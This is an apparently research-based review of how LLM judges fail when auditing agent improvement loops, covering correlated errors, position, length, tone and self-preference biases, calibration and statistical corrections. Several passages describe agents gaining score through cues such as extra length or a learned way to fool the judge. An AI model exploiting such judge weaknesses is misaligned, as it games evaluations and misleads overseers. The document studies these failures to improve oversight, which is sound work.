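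Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so high agreement alone does not show that models are similar. The measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give to each. By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Judges also gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

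The finding that nine judges had about two effective votes, which Gupta and Joshi cite, comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges came from seven model families and decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli found a correlation of 0.391 between the judges' errors, so the nine judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, which would have been almost impossible if their errors were independent. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. Asking the judges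 to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on sentences where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones.

Newer models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. A panel's accuracy is the accuracy of its majority vote.

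| Panel | Average accuracy of its judges | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from three companies, yet together they provided little more independent evidence than one judge. They were still far more accurate than the small models. If two judges each have an error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, both will be wrong on a share e² + ρe(1 − e) of the pairs. That share is about 5% for two of the leading models and 16% for two of the small ones. A panel of all eleven models provided the most independent evidence but was less accurate than the leading three alone.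 On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the panel of eleven was more accurate than the leading three, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

Several judges can also make a small audit look more convincing than it is if each vote counts as a separate result. Their votes on the same pair should count as one result, as should repeated verdicts from one judge. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs and had ten open judges vote on each pair. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they treated a sample's 1,000 votes as separate results, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

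### What a mixed panel can do

The best argument for a mixed panel is that it can expose a preference that only one judge has. *AgensFlow* (Koenigstein, 2026) tested a system that learns which models and skills to use for each kind of task. One version started with experience from other tasks, and another with none. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores had guided the learning, rated the experienced version 0.052 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging Haiku's scores with those of GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-flash reduced the difference to 0.012.

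If Haiku's preference was the same in both gradings, the other two judges rated the experienced version slightly lower, by about 0.008 on average. An audit should therefore leave the in-loop judge out of the average and report its score separately. There were no correct answers to compare with, so the smaller difference is not necessarily closer to the truth. Another of Koenigstein's results held up better, with the system's lead over a fixed pipeline falling only from 0.087 to 0.068.

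Kohli also cites experiments by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge. This is consistent with the evidence on shared errors, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between judges. With a correlation of 0.56, averaging three judges removes about 29% of the random variation in their scores, and adding more judges could never remove more than 44%. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for confident writing.

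A developer choosing a panel therefore needs to consider more than which companies made the models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to choose models without access to their internals. They compressed the text of two models' answers together, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller, and corrected for how often each character appeared. Among 38 models, pairs that differed more by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models that differ more by this measure makes a better panel.

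A more direct test is to give the candidate judges outputs from the improvement loop that a person has confirmed are wrong, and count how many all the judges accept. If they accept many of the same ones, replacing one judge with a different kind of check is likely to help more than adding another judge. For a calculation, the new check could be a judge that commits to its own answer before grading. For code, it could be a new set of tests.

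## Which biases does a judge bring to a comparison?

A judge is biased if a feature unrelated to quality, such as an output's length or its position in the prompt, systematically changes the verdict. A bias does the most harm in an audit when the old and new versions of the agent differ in that feature.

Two studies provide most of the measurements below. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges between April and June 2025. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven LLM judges, five of them models from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text.

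### Separating bias from chance

Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, changed a single feature (the cue) and checked whether the judge now picked a different winner. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the team also sent each original prompt twice and calculated

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a repeat.

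If 15 of 100 verdicts change with the cue and 9 change on a repeat, the excess is 6 points. The team called an excess a bias only if its whole 95% interval was above 5 points.

The 2026 LLM judges tended to avoid whichever answer had an invented citation. Adding one to the worse answer raised their median accuracy from 67% to 89%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 31%. Testing only the worse answer would therefore have made this bias look like good judgement.

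### Position

Lukassen and colleagues measured position bias by swapping the two outputs and counting how often the winner changed. The last two judges in the table are typed decision models.

| Judge | Winner changes after a swap | Winner changes on a repeat | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 |
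| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 |
| Jev 1.13 | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| Tev1 4B | 24% | 0% | 24 |

None of the five 2026 LLM judges met the threshold for a bias, but all eight typed decision models did. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, so an instruction alone does not reliably prevent the bias.

Soumik found almost no position bias in any judge, including GPT-4o, but used a different test, in which each judge saw two copies of the same answer and should have called a tie. When GPT-4o compared different answers and saw each pair once, 4% of its verdicts were ties. When it saw each pair in both orders, ties and order-dependent verdicts together made up 21%. A judge can therefore pass the identical-answer test and still be sensitive to order when the answers differ.

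If an auditor always shows the new version first, a judge that favours the first position gives that version extra wins. Asking in both orders removes this advantage but doubles the number of judgements. For the typed decision models, averaging the probabilities from the two orders changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only Tev1's gain was clearly larger than chance would explain.

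### Length

To separate length from quality, Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers without adding new facts. The longer answers averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning before the verdict | Reasoning, criteria and both orders |
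|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the plain prompt, three judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise ones. Claude's figure is a net difference of only six pairs. The pairs are also an imperfect test of length bias, because in 16 of them the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original.

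In a second test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length to see whether the judges could recognise when a longer answer was better. The judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases, so penalising every long output would penalise some real improvements.

The five 2026 LLM judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. When GPT-4-Turbo padded the better answer, the 2026 judges' excess was 10 to 19 points, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. Part of the penalty may be fair, since padding makes an answer more tedious to read, although the prompt had told the judges to ignore length.

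The same change in an agent could win an audit with one judge and lose it with another. The simplest control for length is to give both versions the same word limit. If the outputs already exist, the auditor can report the win rate separately for pairs of similar length. Soumik also cites a method from Dubois and colleagues that corrects the win rate for length.

### Formatting and tone

Improvement loops often teach an agent to add headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik measured how much judges favor this formatting by showing them the same content in plain prose and in Markdown. Averaged over both presentation orders, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. A score of +0.76 could mean that the judge chose Markdown in 88% of cases and prose in 12%.

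Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to settle what readers want, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The judges' preference was strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, which suggests it partly reflects real usefulness.

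Asking the judge for its reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. An auditor can also convert both outputs to the same format before the judge sees them. This is safe for a written argument, but it could hide a real improvement if a clear table was part of the task.

Tone can have an even larger effect. Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive rewrites often reversed a judge's preference. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had such a tone, the 2026 LLM judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. The median share of verdicts changed was 44% for cheerful rewrites and 80% for angry ones.

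These figures probably overstate the bias. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite of that answer that begins by insulting the reader may no longer be better. The milder changes of tone in a real agent's reports would probably matter less.

The judges' reaction to citations is more worrying for agents that write research reports, because a new version that adds sources might lose credit for doing so. But the test used invented citations, some of them absurd, such as a quotation from Nelson Mandela about birds leaving the nest. Only a test with real sources could show whether the judges distrust citations in general. In an audit, the judge should be able to open the sources.

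A judge may also reward a fluent answer without checking it against the evidence. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had judges score answers to questions about images, then replaced the question with a blank and the image with a black square. A careful judge should lower its score almost to the minimum, because nothing now supports the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 99% of the possible amount on average, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 20%. An auditor can run a similar test by removing the sources from a few prompts. If the scores hardly change, the judge probably isn't using the sources.

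### Self-preference

A model may prefer its own answer to another model's because it is biased or because its answer is better, and the comparison alone cannot show which. Soumik tried to match the depth and style of answers from different model families, but acknowledges that the answers may still have differed in accuracy or completeness.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) estimates a caption's quality from the other judges' scores. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, and every model scored all 54,000 captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 out of 1, while GPT-4o gave the same captions 0.69. That difference alone is weak evidence that Gemini favors its own captions, because Gemini may give higher scores to all captions.

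The team removed this effect in two steps. They first measured how far each judge's average score for a model's captions was from that judge's overall average, in standard deviations. Call this z. They then compared a model's z for its own captions with the z values that all the judges gave those captions:

self-preference = (own z − average z) / standard deviation of z.

Suppose a model gives its own captions a z of 1.5 and three other judges each give them 0.5. The average of the four values is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the self-preference score is about 1.7. If the other judges had also given values close to 1.5, the model's value would not have stood out.

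All twelve models had a self-preference score above zero. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest, 3.02, and the maximum possible with twelve judges is about 3.3. But because the score is divided by the standard deviation, it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the model in the example had given its captions 0.6 instead of 1.5, its score would still be 1.7. The results are good evidence that these models rate their own captions unusually highly, but don't show how many audit verdicts this would change.

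The method also treats the other judges' opinion as the truth. A model may notice a detail the others miss, mention it in its caption, and rightly give that caption a high mark. The method would count this as self-preference. Human marks or known facts are a better standard. The auditor can compare how often a judge accepts wrong outputs from its own family with how often it accepts equally wrong outputs from other families.

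Self-preference often partly cancels out in an audit because the old and new versions run on the same model. It can still matter if the loop has replaced the model or made its writing more like the judge's. In Rao and Callison-Burch's peer-review loop, for example, Gemini both graded the reviews and rewrote the agent's instructions, so the new reviews may have moved closer to Gemini's style.

Using a judge from another model family avoids the most direct form of self-preference. Koyama and colleagues also combined weighted scores from several judges, and report that this reduced self-preference without reducing performance. They tested only short image captions, so their result is weak evidence about judges of long reports.

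### Preference leakage

Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a model because the two are related, for instance because the model was trained on data generated by the judge's model family. Lee and colleagues list it among the known biases of LLM judges.

Suppose a developer trains a Llama agent on reports written by one Claude model and then audits the new version with another Claude model. The new version may have learned Claude's vocabulary and way of organising a report, and the judge may favour its report because of the resemblance. A simple check for self-preference would miss this because Claude wrote neither of the reports being compared.

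Koyama and colleagues found that some models favoured captions from others in their family. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured captions from other LLaVA models. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data may be part of the reason, but these models also share components, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

A cleaner test would train two copies of the same agent, one on Claude's reports and the other on GPT's, and have judges from both families compare the same pairs of outputs. If each judge preferred the copy trained on its own family's reports, a difference in quality could not explain both results.

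A developer can reduce the risk by listing every model that wrote training examples, instructions or feedback for the agent, and choosing an auditing judge from a different model family. Some overlap may remain, because the developer rarely knows what data other companies used to train their models.

### Why bias matters more in an improvement loop

Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias can add up over the rounds of a loop. Suppose an evaluator gives half a point for every extra 100 words, regardless of content. If the loop keeps a version that is 100 words longer in each of ten rounds, the score rises by five points without any improvement in the reports. The longer version will also keep its lead on new tasks, where a lead due to luck would tend to disappear.

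The auditing judge may approve the result if it also likes long reports. In this invented audit, the new version writes longer reports that are no better on average:

| | Pairs | New version wins | Old version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report is clearly better | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| The reports are about equally good | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The judge gets every clear case right, yet the new version wins 60% of the pairs, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%. Collecting 1,000 pairs would narrow the interval to about 57–63% and make the false improvement look more certain. Swapping the order of the reports would not remove the bias, because the longer report is longer in both orders. If the judge had picked at random in the close cases, the new version's expected win rate would have been 50%.

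Most biases also have their greatest effect in close cases. Cues other than emotional tone and citations on the better answer reversed 30% of the verdicts that Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. An audit of a small improvement has many close pairs, so even a judge that is reliable on clear differences can get the overall result wrong.

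A bias can also influence training without reversing any verdicts. The median typed decision model kept the same winner but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts when the cue was emotional tone, citations on the worse answer, position, or a claim that most people preferred one answer. If that probability serves as a reward, the policy can learn to produce the cue even though a count of verdicts shows no change.

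### How well do the remedies work?

Soumik measured how changes to the prompt affected a judge's agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs. In the combined method, the judge gives reasoning and scores on five criteria, then repeats the comparison with the order of the answers swapped.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Explicit criteria | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
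| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Calls per pair | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explicit criteria did little on their own. The combined method clearly improved agreement with people for Claude and Gemini Flash, at a cost of about $0.001 per comparison for Flash and $0.015 for Claude. But it also strengthened the preference for length in four of the five judges and raised Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.73.

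Having the judge compare each pair in both orders lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Soumik counted verdicts that changed with the order as ties, and a tie is always wrong on that benchmark. An audit can avoid counting these pairs as errors by reporting them separately as undecided, but it still loses some correct verdicts.

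Lukassen and colleagues tested explicit criteria by asking the typed decision models a separate question about each of six criteria. This cost about two to six times as much, and cues still reversed about 11% of verdicts. An emotional tone lowered an answer's probability of winning on accuracy almost as much as on helpfulness, so separating the questions did not stop tone from affecting judgements of accuracy.

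A newer judge is not necessarily less biased. Averaged over the twelve tests, the median excess for the 2026 LLM judges was 9.7 points, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. The 2026 judges were much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o but reacted more strongly to padding and to citations on the better answer. A judge from another family may reduce self-preference, but it often shares the other biases. When a cue reversed one 2026 judge's verdict, it reversed a second judge's verdict 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first verdict had stayed the same.

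Typed decision models are cheap enough that it is practical to ask them about each pair in both orders and test many cues. The 2026 LLM judges cost about 37 times as much at the median. But a claim that most people preferred one answer biased five of the eight typed decision models, and the name of a well-known model biased three. Neither cue biased any of the 2026 LLM judges. An auditor who uses a typed decision model should first remove model names, ratings and popularity claims from the outputs.

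## How does a judge lose its calibration, and how can it be corrected?

A judge can be miscalibrated in two ways. Its stated confidence may not match how often it is right, or its acceptance rate may not match the share of outputs that are correct.

Either fault can occur alone. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 outputs a 60% chance of being correct, and 60 of them are. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if the developer treats any chance above 50% as a pass, the judge accepts all 100. Now suppose a second judge accepts 10 of the wrong outputs and rejects 10 of the correct ones. It accepts 60 in total, which is the right acceptance rate, but only 80 of its 100 verdicts are right. If it reports 99% confidence in every verdict, its confidence is far too high.

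An audit's main result depends on the acceptance rate, or on the win rate when the judge compares pairs. The judge's confidence matters when a developer uses it to decide which verdicts a person should check.

### What changes a judge's error rates?

A judge's error rates apply to one model with one prompt, grading one agent's outputs on one kind of task. They can change even if the judge stays the same. In Zhou's experiment, training the agent raised the judge's false positive rate from 0.651 to 0.906. Harder tasks can also raise it, because a judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer to a problem it can't solve.

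A new prompt can change the rates even more. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B grade a set of programs, about 30% of which were correct. With a strict prompt, the judge accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. With a more lenient prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. Its overall acceptance rate on the same programs would therefore rise from about 3% to 94%.

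### Judging newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers from models that were stronger and mostly newer than the models whose answers the judges were trained on. They trained three open models as judges, using three methods for each. Every training pair contained a correct and a wrong answer by the same model to a question with a known answer.

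On competition mathematics, all nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Out-of-date training data was part of the problem, since judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to detect.

The retrained judges did about as well as the original ones on the weaker models' answers, with differences from −3.3 to +2.1 points. This is useful for an audit, which has to grade the original agent as well as the latest one.

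The judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, in 17 of 18 comparisons and by as much as 10.2 points. They were models trained specifically to judge, so the results don't show how much accuracy a large general-purpose model loses when it grades a newer agent.

### Tuning a judge on too few labels

Rewriting a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with a few human labels can make it look better than it is. Wahi revised the instructions of his code-quality judge over six rounds and tested each version on 54 codebases. The table shows how often the judge's rating exactly matched the reference rating, and the average gap between the two on the five-point scale.

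| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

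Four rounds of changes to the content brought no clear progress. The last round kept the rubric the same but made the judge write its reasons before its score. A language model writes its reply in order, so when the score comes first, the reasons can't influence it and tend to justify it instead.

The final judge matched only three more codebases than the original (28 compared with 25), and each figure comes from a single run. The result justifies trying this easy change, but it doesn't rule out that better rubrics could help.

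On the codebases that Wahi used for tuning, the same judge matched 80% of the ratings. He gives the size of this set as 15 in one place and 10 in another. If it was 15, the judge matched the ratings for 12 of those codebases but for only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, but labelling errors may also have contributed. A model supplied 39 of the 54 labels, so a mismatch on any of those could be the labelling model's mistake. Human ratings for even some of the 39 would help separate the two explanations.

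### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a judge's TPR and FPR on the outputs in question, simple algebra can correct its acceptance rate. Recall that when a share p of the outputs is correct,

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 marks 66% of outputs as correct, the corrected rate is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and provides a confidence interval for the result. The method assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the judge guesses randomly, its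 TPR and FPR are equal and the formula divides by zero.

The correction also works for win rates. Suppose the judge picks the new version of an agent in 77% of decided pairs. If it picks the new version in 90% of the pairs where that version is better and 40% of those where it is worse, the corrected win rate is (0.77 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 74%. If the 40% were 60% instead, the corrected win rate would be only 57%.

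### Out-of-date error rates

The correction can be badly wrong if the error rates were measured before the agent changed. The following calculation uses the error rates from one of Zhou's runs, but the calculation itself is not Zhou's. After training, about 20% of the agent's answers were correct, which implies an observed acceptance rate of 0.906 + 0.059 × 0.20, or 0.918.

| Answers graded | Error rates used | Observed rate | Corrected estimate | True rate |
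|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training (TPR 0.964, FPR 0.651) | 0.716 | 21% | 21% |
| After training | Before training (TPR 0.964, FPR 0.651) | 0.918 | 85% | About 20% |
| After training | After training (TPR 0.965, FPR 0.906) | 0.918 | 20% | About 20% |

With the old rates, the agent's accuracy appears to have quadrupled, although it hasn't improved. The fresh rates give the right answer, but only because the table ignores sampling error. Dividing by 0.059 multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 17. With 1,319 answers, the observed rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the corrected estimate has a margin of about 25 points. The FPR is also an estimate. If it were 0.896 instead of 0.906, the corrected estimate would be 32%, and if it were 0.916, 4%.

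Fresh labels are more useful here if the developer uses them to find out what share of the accepted outputs are correct, and what share of the rejected ones. Then

true rate = accepted share × share of accepted outputs that are correct + rejected share × share of rejected outputs that are correct.

In Zhou's run, the judge accepted 91.8% of the answers. About 21% of the accepted answers and 9% of the rejected ones were correct, so the true rate is 0.918 × 0.21 + 0.082 × 0.09, or 20%. With labels for 100 accepted and 20 rejected answers, the margin of error would be about 7 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites simulations in which an estimator of this kind was more precise than the error-rate correction, especially when the judge was poor. But the shares of accepted and rejected answers that are correct depend on how good the agent is, so they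 can't be reused for another version of the agent.

### Sharing error rates between two versions

Reusing one set of error rates for both versions of an agent saves labels, but any difference in how the judge treats the two versions then distorts the comparison. Suppose the judge's FPR is δ higher on the new version's outputs and its TPR is the same. If J is the judge's discrimination on the old version's outputs and p is the new version's true rate, the correction overstates the new version's true rate by

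δ × (1 − p) / J.

In the example from Zhou's run, δ is about 0.255, p is 0.20 and J is 0.313, so the error is about 65 percentage points. The same rise in FPR causes a larger error when the judge discriminates less well to begin with.

Fiedler found large differences in discrimination when two judges graded answers by two models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

| Subject and judge | Discrimination on Gemma 3 12B's answers | Discrimination on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
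|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Correcting both models' results with the same error rates worked fairly well in mathematics, but in biology it could give high confidence that the worse model was better. In a simulation where the true difference between the models was five points, this correction eventually became worse than no correction as the difference in the judge's discrimination on the two models grew.

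Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's discrimination on each model, with an interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, the developer shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. Doing so may be unsafe even if the interval includes zero, because a small set of labels can easily miss a real difference. When discrimination is low on both models, a different formula is unlikely to make the comparison reliable.

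### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

A developer can also combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts without estimating the judge's error rates. This method is called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge grades both that sample and all the rest. The estimate is

human average + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample),

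where λ is a weight. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. With a larger λ, it makes more use of the judge's verdicts.

Suppose a judge compares 1,100 pairs and people label a random 100 of them. In that sample, people prefer the new version in 56 pairs and the judge prefers it in 66. Among the other 1,000 pairs, the judge prefers the new version in 70%. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly fewer wins for the new version than the other pairs do, so the method raises the human figure. With λ = 1, the estimate is 56 + 70 − 66 = 60%. With λ = 0.6, it is about 58%.

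The judge in this example favours the new version more than people do, but that bias cancels out because it affects both of the judge's averages. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The estimate is of what people would have said, so it doesn't correct their mistakes. With a well-chosen λ, it is also at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

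The gain is often modest. If people and the judge agree on 82 of the 100 labelled pairs, the human labels alone give a margin of error of 9.7 points. Adding the judge's verdicts with λ = 0.6 reduces it to 7.7 points, about the same as using 160 human labels alone.

### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on this saving. It depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n human labels are worth at most

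n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one-half. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels, however cleverly the developer combines the two.

Suppose a model and a judge each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, but never the same ones. The judge rejects any answer that differs from its own, so it rejects 20 answers, half of them correct. In this case, combining 100 human labels with the judge's verdicts is at most as good as having 180 human labels for estimating the model's accuracy.

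In experiments with MT-Bench and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This is a serious limitation for a developer whose agent already runs on one of the best models.

Human labels are still necessary when a judge agrees closely with people. If a judge is correct on a share r of outputs, its acceptance rate can still be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, each model's score could be off by 15 points, so without further information the judge can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

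A judge's mistakes can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 10 of the other 20 right and B gets 15. The judge marks an answer as correct if it matches its own, so it gives A 90 points, including 10 for shared mistakes, and gives B, the better model, only 85.

Later work tries to get more from each human label. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a classifier to find comparisons on which the judge is likely to agree with people. In its data, GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.3% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If people's preferences and the judge's each split evenly, that agreement implies a correlation of about 0.37. Without the classifier, adding the judge's labels to 100 human labels would then be worth only about 116 human labels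 in total. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets a developer use earlier answers to choose which models people compare next.

These methods can make better use of labels, but they aren't evidence that a weaker judge can replace people. The more promising way past the limit is to make the judge more accurate than the agent, such as by giving it verified references or tests the agent didn't have.

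### Correcting confidence in many groups at once

A judge's confidence can match its accuracy on average but be too high for some groups of verdicts and too low for others. Suppose a judge is 70% confident in each of 200 verdicts, and 140 are right. Of the 100 verdicts that favor the longer answer, only 60 are right, compared with 80 of the 100 that favor the shorter one. Raising or lowering all the confidence scores together would not fix this.

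Multicalibration requires a judge's confidence to match how often it is right within each of many groups, which can overlap. For example, a pair of answers can belong both to the group in which the first answer is longer and to the group in which the judge's own model family wrote the second. Confidence must also match accuracy at each confidence level, so overconfidence at 90% can't cancel out underconfidence at 60%.

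*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that corrects a judge's confidence after it has given its verdict. CaLLM converts both answers into numbers that represent their content, takes the difference, and combines it with the judge's original confidence. An algorithm then uses human preferences to find groups of answer pairs where the confidence is consistently too high or too low, and adjusts it. If the adjusted confidence crosses 50%, the verdict changes too.

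If the developer names a group in advance, the method limits its average error at each confidence level to

α × τ / P.

Here P is the share of all pairs that are in the group at that confidence level, α is the tolerance the algorithm achieves, and τ allows for random variation. Since τ shrinks more slowly than P, the guarantee is weaker for rare groups. A group that is 100 times rarer has a limit roughly 10 times looser. For groups the developer hasn't named, the guarantee also depends on how well the numerical representation captures the group or the judge's errors.

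The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge on five sets of human preferences. CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The largest reductions from the other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. The table shows the largest remaining error among the position groups.

| Dataset | Pairs | Groups not named | Groups named |
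|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4% | 12.5% |

Naming the groups helped on every dataset. The errors are larger on the smaller datasets, partly because the algorithm has fewer labels to learn from and partly because random variation inflates the measured error. Accuracy also rose by 4.6 points on average, with an increase from 63% to 69% on PKU.

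These results come from dividing each dataset into five parts, correcting the judge on four and testing it on the fifth. The test pairs therefore resembled the training pairs, so the experiments don't show whether the correction would still work if an agent learned a new way to fool the judge. The method also treats people's preferences as the truth. If the labellers favour long answers for no good reason, a well-calibrated judge will predict that preference.

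### Detecting a change in the judge

When an agent's score falls, the agent may have become worse, or the company that supplies the judge may have changed the judge's underlying model. To distinguish the two, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current judge regularly re-grade an anchor, which is a fixed set of old outputs with human labels. The outputs and labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

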